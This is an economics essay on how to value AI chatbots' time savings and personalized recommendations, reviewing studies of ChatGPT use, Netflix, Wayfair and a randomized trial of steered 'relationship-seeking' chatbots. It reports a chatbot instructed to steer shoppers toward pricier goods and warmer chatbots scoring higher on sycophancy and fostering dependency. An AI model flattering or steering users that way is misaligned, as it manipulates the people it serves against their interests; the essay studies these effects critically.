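Blank and colleagues could not see how many chores people finished, so they inferred the gain in efficiency from a model of how households divide their time. They first needed to know how people normally use extra time online, and they estimated this from rainfall, which keeps people indoors. When total browsing rose by 1%, leisure browsing rose by 1.374% and productive browsing by 0.931%. By this pattern, the growth in leisure browsing after adoption should have come with a large rise in productive browsing. The researchers attributed the shortfall to ChatGPT, on the reasoning that people needed less time for each task:

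(0.931 / 1.374) × 1.512 − 0.011 ≈ 1.014

A rise of 1.014 in logs is an increase of 176%, the top of the paper's preferred range of efficiency gains. The bottom of the range, 76%, comes from assuming that ChatGPT also made leisure browsing more efficient, by half as much as productive browsing. Other plausible settings in the paper give gains as low as 1%.

These figures are what the paper calls "scaled" gains, although Stanford's *AI's big productivity boost?* describes them as how much more efficiently people do digital chores. The 1.014 is the logarithm of the actual speed-up, multiplied by (1 − η), where η is higher if the value of extra productive time falls more slowly. At the researchers' middle setting, η is about 0.84, so the multiplier is 0.16. Without the scaling, the 76% becomes a speed-up of about 32 times, and the 176% becomes more than 500 times. No chatbot makes the average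 online chore 500 times faster, so either the estimated shift in browsing is too large or the model leaves something out. The paper's comparison with workplace experiments, where gains were roughly 25% to 56%, is also misleading because the workplace gains are not scaled.

The model multiplies a household's taste for an activity by its efficiency at it, so data on time use cannot separate the two. Blank and colleagues assumed that tastes stayed fixed when a household adopted ChatGPT. If adopters had grown fonder of leisure browsing, the formula would count their extra hours on Instagram as evidence that they were doing chores faster.

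### Time saved at work

Workers also seem to take some of the time AI saves them as leisure, often while still at work. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. They asked how AI had changed the time each task took and how much the worker now produced, relative to a pre-AI output of 100. The 37.4% who had used AI for work in the previous week reported that it cut their working time by an average of 3.8%, which comes to 1.4% across all workers. Problem-solving and data analysis sped up most, by 11.8%, while a few tasks, such as handling customer complaints, took longer.

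Workers who saved more time did not report larger increases in output (the correlation was 0.008), and Suh and Oh concluded that workers took the gains mainly as leisure on the job. This is plausible where an employer expects a fixed amount of work, but the correlation does not establish it, since it would also be near zero if AI raised everyone's output by the same amount or if people misjudged either quantity.

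On-the-job leisure rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points of time at work, which also looks too small to account for the time saved. For someone who spends 40 hours a week at work and is active for 36 of them, saving 3.8% of active time frees 82 minutes, but 1.3% of 40 hours is only 31 minutes. Some users may have gone home earlier. However, in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found no effect of AI chatbots on recorded hours or earnings in Denmark two years after ChatGPT's launch, and they could rule out effects larger than 2%.

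Workers benefit from on-the-job leisure, but neither wages nor output figures capture this benefit. With output held constant, Korean users who saved 10% of their working time reported a rise in job satisfaction about 0.4 points larger than those who saved none, on a scale from −5 to +5. The monetary value of this leisure is less clear. Heckman's (2014) *Introduction to A Theory of the Allocation of Time by Gary Becker* sets out a simple version of Becker's model in which every hour, including leisure on the job, is worth the wage. But a worker who finishes early and has to stay at her desk cannot use the spare half-hour to work for another employer or be with her children, so it may be worth much less to her than half an hour's pay.

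### When saved time goes into a feed

Suppose AI saves a woman half an hour of paperwork. She earns $20 an hour, so the standard method values the time at $10. She spends the half hour scrolling through a feed, which she values at $5 an hour, so she gets only $2.50 from it.

Becker's model rules out this gap if she can choose her working hours, because she would scroll less and work more until the last minutes of each were worth the same. If her employer fixes her hours, the gap can exist, since she cannot turn the half-hour into pay. Even then, in the model, she scrolls at $5 an hour only when nothing else she could do with the time is worth more to her. If reading a novel were worth $12 an hour, she would read instead. On that assumption, if she scrolls, $2.50 is the correct value of the half-hour AI saved.

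Poor self-control allows a larger gap. Suppose that half an hour of scrolling at midnight gives her $8 of enjoyment at once and costs her $5.50 in tiredness the next day, for a net value of $2.50. Half an hour of extra sleep would be worth $10 the next day. If she gives half weight to everything after the present moment, as in the earlier example of the late-night listener, her choice depends on when she makes it:

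| | Value of scrolling | Value of sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in the morning | ½ × (8 − 5.50) = $1.25 | ½ × 10 = $5 |
| Choosing at midnight | 8 − ½ × 5.50 = $5.25 | ½ × 10 = $5 |

She plans to sleep but scrolls instead. AI gave her an opportunity worth $10, but she got only $2.50 from it, so pricing her time at the wage overstates her benefit by $7.50. Experiments on phone use have found that such lapses are common, so the total error could be large.

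If a year of recommendations had instead changed her tastes so that she valued scrolling at $20 an hour, the half-hour would be worth $10 by her new tastes and $2.50 by her old ones.

The prices people name for giving up AI offer a rough check on estimates of the time it saves. American users wanted an average of $124.50 a month, equivalent to about six hours at $20 an hour, and a median of $11.48, equivalent to about 34 minutes. Many users may save little time, or value the time they save at well below $20 an hour. People presumably count the time AI saves them when they name a price, so adding a separate estimate of time savings would count the same benefit twice.

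### Enjoyable tasks and fading skills

Pricing saved time at the wage also assumes that people get nothing from the task except its result. Heckman noted this limitation of Becker's model, which Robert Pollak and Michael Wachter had pointed out in 1975. In the model, parents value their children but not the hours they spend raising them. A fuller calculation subtracts what the task itself was worth:

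gain from saved time = value of its new use − enjoyment of the task − value of the practice

Someone who saves half an hour of planning a holiday may lose some enjoyment. If she valued the enjoyment of planning at $12 an hour and values her new use of the time at $20 an hour, she gains $10 − $6 = $4. The browsing study cannot make this adjustment, because it labels travel booking and shopping as productive whether or not people enjoy them.

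Suh and Oh asked workers which of their tasks gave them a sense of achievement. The share of time spent on these tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. Relatively few workers were clearly better off in both time and mix of tasks. A designer who spends less time drawing and more time checking drawings may save hours and still like her job less.

Doing a task has value as practice when it keeps up a skill. Becker used the term "productive consumption" for activities such as sleep, food and even some play that also contribute to a person's earnings. An hour spent on them costs less than an hour's wage because the person later earns back some of the lost pay. Writing a report without AI can work the same way. If the half hour it takes is valued at $10 and the writing preserves $3 worth of future skill, handing the report to a chatbot gains the writer $7 rather than $10.

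A writer who foresees this loss can weigh it against the time saved, and may reasonably let the skill fade if she expects to always have the tool. If she wrongly believes her skill will last, she will delegate too much. If she knows it will fade but keeps putting off practice, the problem is self-control.

Fading skills can inflate estimates of time saved, just as they can inflate survey valuations. Suppose a writer's time is worth $20 an hour, and a report takes her an hour on her own or half an hour with AI. AI saves her $10 of time. After a year without practice, the same report would take her an hour and a half on her own, but it still takes half an hour with AI. The measured saving doubles to $20 only because she has become slower at working without AI.

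## Valuing personalization

Personalized recommendations can benefit consumers by reducing the time and effort they spend searching and by leading them to things that suit them better, which economists call a better match. The University of Florida's *How valuable are online product recommendations to consumers* describes a nine-week randomized study at a US retailer of clothing and home goods. Recommendations made shoppers more likely to buy by helping them find products that were cheaper, closer to their tastes, or both. The benefit was larger in categories where prices and tastes varied more.

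The value of personalization depends on how much tastes vary, because a bestseller list already provides some of the information in a personalized list. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) models an item's value as the sum of a part that everyone shares, such as how well a lamp is made, and a part that differs from person to person. A public ranking reveals only the shared part, so it is nearly as useful as a personalized list if tastes barely differ. Such a ranking helps much less when each item can go to only one person, as with apartments, because it leads everyone to pursue the same few.

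### The surplus formula

To put a money value on both gains, economists use a discrete-choice model, which describes how people pick one item from a list. The utility of item j to a shopper is v_j + e_j. The first term is the part that economists can estimate, including the item's quality, its price and the effort of finding it. The second is a random part that covers everything else. Under the usual assumption about the random part (independent draws from an extreme-value distribution), the chance of choosing item j is:

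share choosing j = exp(v_j) / [exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_n)]

The shopper takes whichever item is best for her, so her expected benefit is the expected value of the highest utility on the list. This turns out to be the logarithm of the denominator above, plus a constant that cancels when economists compare two situations. Dividing by a, the marginal utility of money (how much utility she gets from one more dollar), turns the result into dollars:

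consumer surplus = (1/a) × ln[exp(v_1) + … + exp(v_n)] + constant

Economists usually estimate a from how people respond to prices. If raising an item's price by $1 lowers its utility by 0.2, then a is 0.2.

Suppose a shop sells three lamps. Lamp A suits a shopper best, but it is on the tenth page of results. The effort of finding it would lower her utility by 2 units, and she would pay $10 to avoid it. A recommender moves the lamp to the top of the first page.

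| Lamp | Utility after paying the price | Utility without the recommender | Utility with the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without the recommender, the logarithm is ln(e¹ + e² + e¹) ≈ 2.5514, and she buys lamp A 21% of the time. With it, the logarithm is ln(e³ + e² + e¹) ≈ 3.4076, and she buys lamp A 67% of the time. The recommender is worth (3.4076 − 2.5514) / 0.2, or about $4.28. Of this, $2.12 is saved search, since 21% of the time she would have searched for and bought lamp A anyway, and the recommender spares her $10 of effort. The other $2.16 comes from better matches when she switches to lamp A from another lamp.

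Full models of search are more complicated, because a shopper does not know how good a hidden lamp is until she finds it. A known weakness of the formula is that every extra item raises the surplus, even a copy of one already on sale. If a shop sold one lamp and added nine identical ones, the formula would add ln(10) / 0.2, or about $11.50, to each customer's surplus, because each copy gets its own random draw. Economists reduce this problem by using models in which similar products compete for the same people.

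### Personalized rankings at a furniture retailer

The value of a recommender also depends on what people would see without it. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) reports a randomized experiment at the online furniture retailer Wayfair, in which some shoppers saw products in a personalized order and others all saw the same ranking, based on sales. Personalization led to more purchases and more searching. The paper then estimates a model of search and uses it to infer the objective of the retailer's algorithm. The algorithm gave some weight to profit, but consumer surplus was still substantially higher than under the sales-based ranking.

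Personalization could save search effort even though searching increased. A shopper who likes the first page has more reason to look at the second. When each good find takes less effort, she may look for more of them, just as people sometimes spend more on a product after its price falls. The number of pages someone views therefore does not show whether searching has become easier.

Product returns are better evidence of match quality, because people decide whether to return a product after seeing it at home. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, again compared personalized rankings with bestseller rankings, in a two-year experiment with 9 million Wayfair shoppers. Shoppers who saw personalized rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same product category.

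Korganbekova and Zuber also retrained Wayfair's algorithm on only the last seven days of each person's browsing, to imitate a privacy restriction in the Safari browser. In their simulation, consumer welfare fell from $25 to $18. The retailer personalizes in both cases, so the $7 difference measures the value to consumers of better data, not the whole value of personalization. Price-sensitive shoppers lost more than others, and with less data, the algorithm relied more on popular products.

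Defaulting to popular products hurts people with unusual tastes, even if the service is designed only to please its users. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) models such a service as an algorithm with a noisy measure of each person's taste. Suppose 10% of listeners want jazz and 90% want pop, and the typical error is half the distance between the two groups' average scores. In the model, the algorithm then plays jazz to 46% of the jazz lovers and pop to 98% of the pop lovers. Average surplus would not show this difference. The result depends on measuring both groups' tastes equally badly, and a minority whose tastes are easier to measure can do better than the majority.

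### Netflix without its recommender

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) applied a discrete-choice model to 35 days of viewing by about 2 million US Netflix users in early 2025. Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and the sixth was a paid contractor. Each day in the model, a user picks one of about 7,000 titles or watches nothing. A title's utility depends on how well it fits the user's tastes, which the model infers from what she has already watched. A recommendation from Netflix raises that utility by an amount that depends on where the title appears on the home page.

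Netflix recommends titles to people who are likely to watch them anyway, so comparing users who saw a recommendation with users who did not would exaggerate its effect. The researchers instead used the variation in recommendations that remains after accounting for the information the recommender has about each user. Much of this variation comes from deliberate random exploration. They checked their model against a separate experiment in which eight groups of about a million users each saw more of some kinds of title and less of others. The model's predictions of what people would watch instead had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results.

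They then simulated three replacements for the current system. Engagement here means the chance that a user watches anything on a given day, and concentration is an index that rises when fewer titles account for more of the viewing.

| Replacement | Change in engagement | Change in concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
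| Matrix factorization, a method Netflix used around 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

The estimated effect of the current system is four times larger when it is compared with random titles than with an older form of personalization. The popularity list is the natural baseline for measuring the value of personalization itself, while the older method is the natural baseline for measuring the value of ten years of technical progress. The simulations may underestimate the loss from switching to any of these three alternatives, because they leave out that users who got worse recommendations would probably come to trust them less.

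Most of the effect depends on showing titles to the right people. Zielnicki and colleagues compared a user to whom Netflix recommends a title with an average user who does not see the recommendation. About 51% of the difference in their chances of watching is because the first user was more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 42% is because the first user responds more strongly to the recommendation, and only 7% is the effect a recommendation would have on an average user. Moderately popular titles gained most from this targeting.

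The researchers declined to turn these results into a precise estimate of consumer welfare, partly because subscribers pay the same fee whatever they watch, so their viewing does not reveal the marginal utility of money. It is also unclear whether the bonus reflects useful information about a title or only the title's prominence on the screen, and the two have different implications for welfare.

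The surplus formula cannot distinguish between these, because in a simple version of the model surplus depends only on engagement. If watching nothing has a utility of zero, the logarithm in the formula equals −ln(1 − engagement). For a user who watches on 50% of days, it is 0.69, and a 12% fall in engagement, to 44% of days, lowers it to 0.58. Anything that increases viewing, including autoplay, would count as a benefit to her, as it would in estimates based on time spent online.

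### When prices respond

The Wayfair experiments compared groups of shoppers on the same site, where sellers had no reason to charge one group more than the other. If a site personalizes everyone's rankings, however, sellers may change their prices. *The Personalization Paradox* (Kaye, 2025) simulates this for hotel bookings. With prices fixed, personalized rankings would raise consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue. Once hotels adjusted their prices, consumer surplus would fall by about 5% of booking revenue, while hotel profits would rise by 4.9%.

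The economist Andrey Minaev found a similar pattern in data from the travel site Expedia and measured the two benefits of personalization separately. The average consumer gained $1.10 from less searching and $0.70 from a better-fitting hotel, but lost $4.90 through higher prices, for a net loss of $3.10.

Prices rise because each hotel faces guests who already like what it offers and are less likely to leave over a few dollars. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* adds that a price cut improves a hotel's position less on a personalized ranking than on one that is the same for everyone. The cut therefore wins fewer extra customers, and pricing algorithms have less reason to compete on price. Both hotel estimates depend on models of how sellers would respond, and the response would be weaker where sellers face strong competition from other sites.

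A company can also charge each customer a different price. In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2017) ran a randomized pricing experiment at a large digital company and used the results to train a model of demand. They found that personalized prices would lower total consumer surplus by 23% compared with the most profitable single price, even though more than 60% of customers would pay less.

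These two results are compatible because the customers who pay more can lose more than the others gain. Suppose three people value a service at $6, $12 and $30. At a single price of $10, the second and third buy it, and total consumer surplus is $2 + $20 = $22. If the company instead charges them $5, $9 and $25, all three buy, and two of them face a price below $10. But total consumer surplus falls to $1 + $3 + $5 = $9.

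Consumer surplus fell by 47% compared with its level at the price the company had been charging. The two percentages together imply that about 31 points of this fall would have come from raising the single price to its most profitable level, and only 16 from personalizing it. How harmful personalized pricing looks therefore depends on the baseline, as does the value of Netflix's recommender.

### Products that look better than they are

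A recommender can also mislead people about quality. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues modelled this in *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*. In their model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products, and she slowly learns how good they are. Some products are "glossy", with features that make them seem better than they are and delay her discovery of their faults. With enough data on other customers, the platform can learn which products are glossy before she does.

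Whether this harms the user depends on how long the gloss lasts. If it wears off quickly, she soon stops buying a bad product, so the platform does better by using its knowledge to steer her to good ones. If it lasts, the platform can keep profiting from selling her attractive products of low quality. A larger catalog makes this worse because it gives the platform more such products to choose from, whereas in the surplus formula an extra product can only help. The model does not show how common long-lasting gloss is, which probably varies a great deal between products. For example, a buyer finds out within days that a chair is uncomfortable but may never find out that a vitamin pill does nothing.

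In the lamp example, suppose lamp A is easy to find and its true utility is only 1, but a glossy recommendation makes it look like 3. The shopper buys it 67% of the time, up from 21%, just as when the recommender saved her a search, so the formula again gives a gain of $4.28. But each time she buys lamp A, she gets 2 units less utility than she expected, so her true expected utility is 3.4076 − 0.6652 × 2 ≈ 2.0771. Without the recommendation it was 2.5514, so she is about $2.37 worse off with it.

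A provider may be able to slow consumers' learning without knowing which products they overrate. Della Lena and colleagues showed that when a provider knows nothing about a consumer's tastes, the most effective way to do this is to keep offering the combinations that already dominate her past consumption. Ordinary popularity bias in a recommender can therefore preserve mistaken beliefs even if no one intends it to.

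A laboratory experiment by Zac and Gal (2026) provides some early evidence on steering by shopping chatbots. Each of the 265 participants had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they did not spend. A control group used ordinary online search. The others had help from ChatGPT, from Gemini, or from a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products. People who used a chatbot spent more, and those with the steering version spent over €1 more on average. The products they bought had no better Amazon ratings.

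Ordinary search tended to show best sellers, while the chatbots favored established brands, which often cost more. Participants who used a chatbot also reported less trust and found the task harder, so the extra spending does not seem to reflect greater confidence in the advice. If the more expensive shirts were no better, buyers lost the extra €1. But average ratings are a rough measure of quality, and some people may like a branded shirt enough to pay €1 more for it. The steering version shows what a retailer could do with a chatbot, rather than what most chatbots do now.

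Conventional rankings can have the same effect. In *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, a research paper for the UK government, Human and Jones (2024) found that rankings designed around commercial goals led people to overspend compared with random rankings. At Wayfair, by contrast, personalization helped consumers even though the algorithm gave some weight to profit. Donnelly and his co-authors suggested that a retailer may serve its customers well to keep them. That incentive is weaker when customers cannot tell they have paid too much.

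Sales figures do not show which of these effects is at work. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (2025) describes experiments in which a large online retailer added generative AI to seven customer-facing parts of its service. Sales rose by between 0% and 16.3%, with prices held constant. Customers may have found better products or seen more persuasive descriptions, and the formula would show a gain in either case.

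### Whether users can judge a recommender

If people could recognize a good recommender, they could protect themselves by choosing one, and economists could measure its value by asking what they would pay for it. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested whether they can in an online experiment with 284 Americans. In each round, participants chose from a list of ten lotteries with prizes of $0, $5 and $10. One algorithm ranked the lotteries by how much the participant should like them, based on an earlier measure of their attitude to risk. The other also favored lotteries that were cheap for the platform to pay out.

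The second algorithm did what a self-interested platform would want. The lotteries participants chose under it were worth $0.57 less per round to someone neutral about risk, and people with strong attitudes to risk usually lost less. Participants adapted somewhat, taking the top lottery 45% of the time under the better algorithm but only 21% under the worse one. They spent about 18 seconds on each choice under both, so the better algorithm did not save them time.

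After ten rounds with each algorithm, participants received $1 and could spend it to change the odds of which algorithm they would get in the last ten rounds. Each algorithm's chance started at 50%, and each percentage point cost 2 cents. On average, participants spent 14 cents in favor of the better algorithm. Three factors together explained only about 3% of the variation in what they paid: how much they had gained from the better algorithm, how much time it had saved them, and which algorithm they had used first.

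Schleef concluded that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because paying was not worthwhile for anyone. It cost $1 to raise the chance of getting the chosen algorithm from 50% to 100%, which brought half the difference in value between the algorithms. Paying therefore made sense only if that difference exceeded $2, and it did not at any level of risk aversion. Participants should have paid nothing whether the difference was 20 cents or $1.50, so perfectly calculating participants would also have shown no link between payment and gain.

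The more revealing result is that people paid at all, even though neither the money nor the time saved justified it. Some may have found the better list more pleasant to use, while others may have misjudged its value. Either way, what users say they would pay for a better feed may be a poor measure of how much its recommendations improve their choices. Real products would probably be harder to judge than these lotteries, which displayed their odds on the screen.

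### Utilities that do not depend on the recommender

All of these estimates assume that the recommender does not change how much people value the items themselves, so the same utilities apply with and without the recommender.

The Netflix model comes closest to relaxing this assumption, because it updates a user's tastes as her viewing history grows. If she watches a sports film and then a series about racing, her estimated taste for sport rises. But the film may have given her a new interest in sport or only revealed one she already had. Zielnicki and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations, because they aimed to predict what people watch next.

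The difference matters for welfare. Suppose again that lamp A is easy to find and has a utility of 1, and that the shopper knows exactly what it is like. After months of recommendations she comes to like it more, and its utility rises to 3. Her purchases change just as they did when the recommender saved her a search and when it misled her, so the formula again gives $4.28, but now it subtracts a value under her old tastes from a value under her new ones. By her new tastes alone, the recommender is worth $2.16, because without it she would have kept choosing lamps that she now likes less, while by her old tastes it has cost her $2.37.

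## Evidence that AI systems change what people value

The shopper who grows to like lamp A after months of recommendations is hypothetical. To find out whether real systems change people's preferences, researchers have to rule out learning, habit and advice, any of which can lead to the same purchases.

### What a study has to show

People choose products that already suit them, so studies of whether an AI system changes what people value should assign its use at random. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a survey in which users of Replika, a companionship chatbot, felt closer to it than to anyone except a family member. Replika may have created this attachment, or people with few close friends may be more likely to install it. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving access to randomly chosen people, or by paying randomly chosen users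 to go without it.

The effect should also last after the exposure ends. An evening of jazz can put a listener in the mood for more of it without changing what she will want next month.

Finally, researchers have to measure beliefs separately from tastes. Suppose a listener values an album only for its improvisation:

value of album = value of each unit of improvisation × units she expects

Suppose a listener values each unit of some feature of an album at $2 and expects three units, so she would pay $6. After a year of recommendations, she would pay $12. Her taste has changed if she now values each unit at $4, but only her belief has changed if she still values a unit at $2 and expects six of them. She would pay $12 either way, so researchers also need to ask what she thinks the album is like, or test her with albums she already knows well.

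A habit can pass all these tests, because it can last for weeks without any change in belief. A listener may start the same playlist every evening without enjoying it more than she used to. To detect this, researchers need to know what she plays and either how much she enjoys it or what she would choose in advance.

### Four weeks without Facebook

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when people stop using Facebook. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, they asked 2,743 users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Of those who asked for less than $102, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and kept the rest as a control group.

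People who had spent the month off Facebook later wanted less money to go without it for a further period than the control group, who had kept their accounts. Several weeks after the experiment, they still reported using the Facebook app over a fifth less than the control group. The month away also slightly improved their subjective well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average).

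The experiment used random assignment, and its effect outlasted the payments. It shows that what people say Facebook is worth depends partly on whether they have been using it. But some participants may have learned that life without Facebook was better than they expected, some may have lost the habit of opening the app, and others may have come to care less about what it offers. The fall in valuations does not show how much each of these changes contributed.

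Suppose a user wants $80 to stop using a service for a month and, after that month, $60 to stay away for another. The surplus depends on why her price fell.

- If she has learned what life without Facebook is like, $60 is the better-informed figure and $80 was a mistake.
- If her habit has faded, part of the $80 was the one-off discomfort of breaking it. Multiplying $80 by twelve to get an annual value would count that discomfort twelve times.
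- If her tastes have changed, neither figure corrects the other. Facebook is worth $80 by the tastes she had as a user and $60 by the tastes she has now.

Later work supports the habit explanation without excluding the others. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found that people paid temporarily to use social media less kept using it less after the payments ended. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger deactivation experiment, run around the 2020 election. Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. These results support the earlier finding on well-being but are not evidence for or against the fall in valuations.

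### What film recommendations teach

MovieLens is a noncommercial website that recommends films but does not show them. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, followed more than 1,000 of its users for six months to find out why recommending films leads people to watch more of them. For each user, they randomly divided the 750 films that the site's algorithm ranked highest into three groups. The site recommended films only from the first group. The researchers asked users about films in the first two groups, so that users would think about films in the second without seeing them recommended. They did not ask about films in the third group.

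Users watched 1.2% of the films in the third group, which were neither asked about nor recommended. Asking users about a film raised that share by only 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the share by 1.8 points. Recommendations must therefore do more than remind people that a film exists.

The researchers also asked users how good they expected unwatched films to be and how sure they were. When users were very unsure about a film, a recommendation reduced their uncertainty and moved their expectations toward the site's prediction. Recommendations also led users to look for more information, raising the chance that they would open a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from 1.2%. The study may understate the effect on beliefs, because users who were fully persuaded by a recommendation would have watched the film, and the questions covered only unwatched films.

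This looks like learning, because there is no obvious reason a change in taste would depend on how unsure a user was beforehand. But the survey cannot entirely rule out a change in taste, because users rated how good a film would be for them, which depends on their tastes as well as on the film. A user who has begun to care more about suspense will expect more from a thriller even if she has learned nothing new about it.

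Learning about a genre can also look like a growing taste for it. Aridor and colleagues found that watching a film changed people's beliefs about similar films, but a recommendation alone did not. In their model, a user who enjoys one thriller becomes less uncertain about other thrillers and is more likely to watch them, even though her tastes don't change.

### Ratings that influence opinions

Recommendations may also affect what people think of something after they have tried it. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) tested this in three laboratory experiments. They showed participants predicted ratings for television programs or jokes, and secretly set some of these ratings too high or too low. Participants' own ratings moved toward the numbers they had seen, an effect called anchoring. The shift grew in proportion to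 the distortion and also depended on how reliable participants thought the system was.

Unfamiliarity with the program cannot explain this result in the experiments where participants had just watched it. But they gave their ratings immediately, so the experiments do not show a lasting effect. Someone unsure whether to give three stars or four may also copy the system's rating without having enjoyed the program any more.

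In *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018), the same researchers reported that randomly assigned recommendations changed how much participants would pay for songs, so the effect is not limited to star ratings. The recommendations could still have worked as advice, because a buyer may reasonably take a high rating as a sign that she will continue to enjoy a song. The anchoring experiments show that recommenders can influence judgments as people form them, but this is not enough to show a change in taste.

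### A month with a friendlier chatbot

The strongest evidence on chatbots comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which reports two randomized trials run in Britain between April and June 2025. The researchers varied how much a chatbot tried to form a relationship with its user. A relationship-seeking chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have experiences of its own and told the user more about itself over time, while a relationship-avoiding one was cold and formal.

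The researchers controlled this behavior with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the internal calculations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B. They trained the vector on pairs of replies so that adding it made the warmer reply more likely and subtracting it made the colder one more likely. A multiplier, λ, set how strongly the vector was applied. The five versions had λ at −1 (coldest), −0.5, 0 (the unaltered model), 0.5 and 1 (warmest).

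Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them by asking the model to behave differently. In simulated conversations where a user did this, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, 2,028 adults, recruited to match the UK population by age, gender and race, signed up to talk to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or British politics, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Of the 1,996 who began, 91% finished. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single conversation and answered further questions a month later.

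The table compares people in the main trial who used relationship-seeking versions with those who used relationship-avoiding ones. All outcomes are on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not statistically significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
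| Feeling understood | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| Belief that AI systems are really conscious | +4.9 |

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking an experience, or getting pleasure from it, and wanting it, or being motivated to seek it out. The two usually go together, but in severe addiction, for example, people may pursue a drug more and more while enjoying it less. Choices tend to reveal wanting, so an economist who relies on them may count such a person as better off.

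In the first session, participants found relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Ratings of the warmer chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the colder ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like the colder chatbots rather than tiring of the warmer ones.

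Attachment grew over the same period. Sadness when the week's conversations ended rose by an average of 1.9 points per week across all versions, and somewhat faster for the warmer ones. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed, so their attachment did not reflect a stronger sense of connection. By the end of the study, users of the warmer versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this intention a month later, which suggests that repeated use matters.

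Wanting increased while liking fell for 23% of participants, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. They estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot rather than a relationship-avoiding one. The estimate rose to one additional person for every 11 when the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed personal matters.

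Sadness may not be a good measure of wanting. It rose mainly in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sad to lose something without craving it. The researchers also let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had had only one conversation, but people were not randomly assigned to the two trials. Within the main trial, users of warmer and colder versions did not clearly differ on average.

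If how much people want a chatbot determines how much money they demand to give it up, an economist could measure a rising surplus while people enjoy the chatbot less. The trial did not test this possibility because it did not ask participants how much they would demand.

### Taste, belief or habit

The trial shows that the kind of chatbot people use for a month affects how much they want AI companionship afterward. Demand for companionship is therefore partly endogenous, but it is less clear that tastes have changed. The researchers took their final measurements on the last day of use, so nobody knows how long the extra demand lasted. If it came from habit, it might fade within weeks.

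Users of the warmer versions also became more inclined to think that AI systems are really conscious. Someone who comes to believe that a chatbot has feelings has a new reason to want its company, even if her tastes have not changed. An economist could correct for that belief if it is false, but not for a change in taste.

The warmer versions also scored higher on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them. The score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Some of the warmer versions' appeal may therefore have come from telling people what they wanted to hear.

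### The dose-response curve

As λ rose from −1 to 1, engagement, attachment and the desire for future companionship all peaked around 0.5 and were lower at 1, so people did not always prefer more warmth. Kirk and colleagues suggested that strong displays of emotion or claims of lived experience make people uncomfortable when they come from a machine. The exact position of the peak is uncertain because the study tested only five values of λ.

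Moderate warmth was also close to what people were already getting. The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had increased by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model was equivalent to λ = 0.28. The trend matters beyond companionship apps because about two-thirds of participants who had previously used AI for companionship or emotional support had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT.

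### Well-being and short-term ratings

The trial found no sign that people wanted a chatbot more because it was good for them. After four weeks, relationship-seeking had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% range −0.05 to 0.05) or on social health, which covers loneliness and connection to other people (0.04, 95% range −0.02 to 0.10). The warmer versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation, but this benefit shrank over the month.

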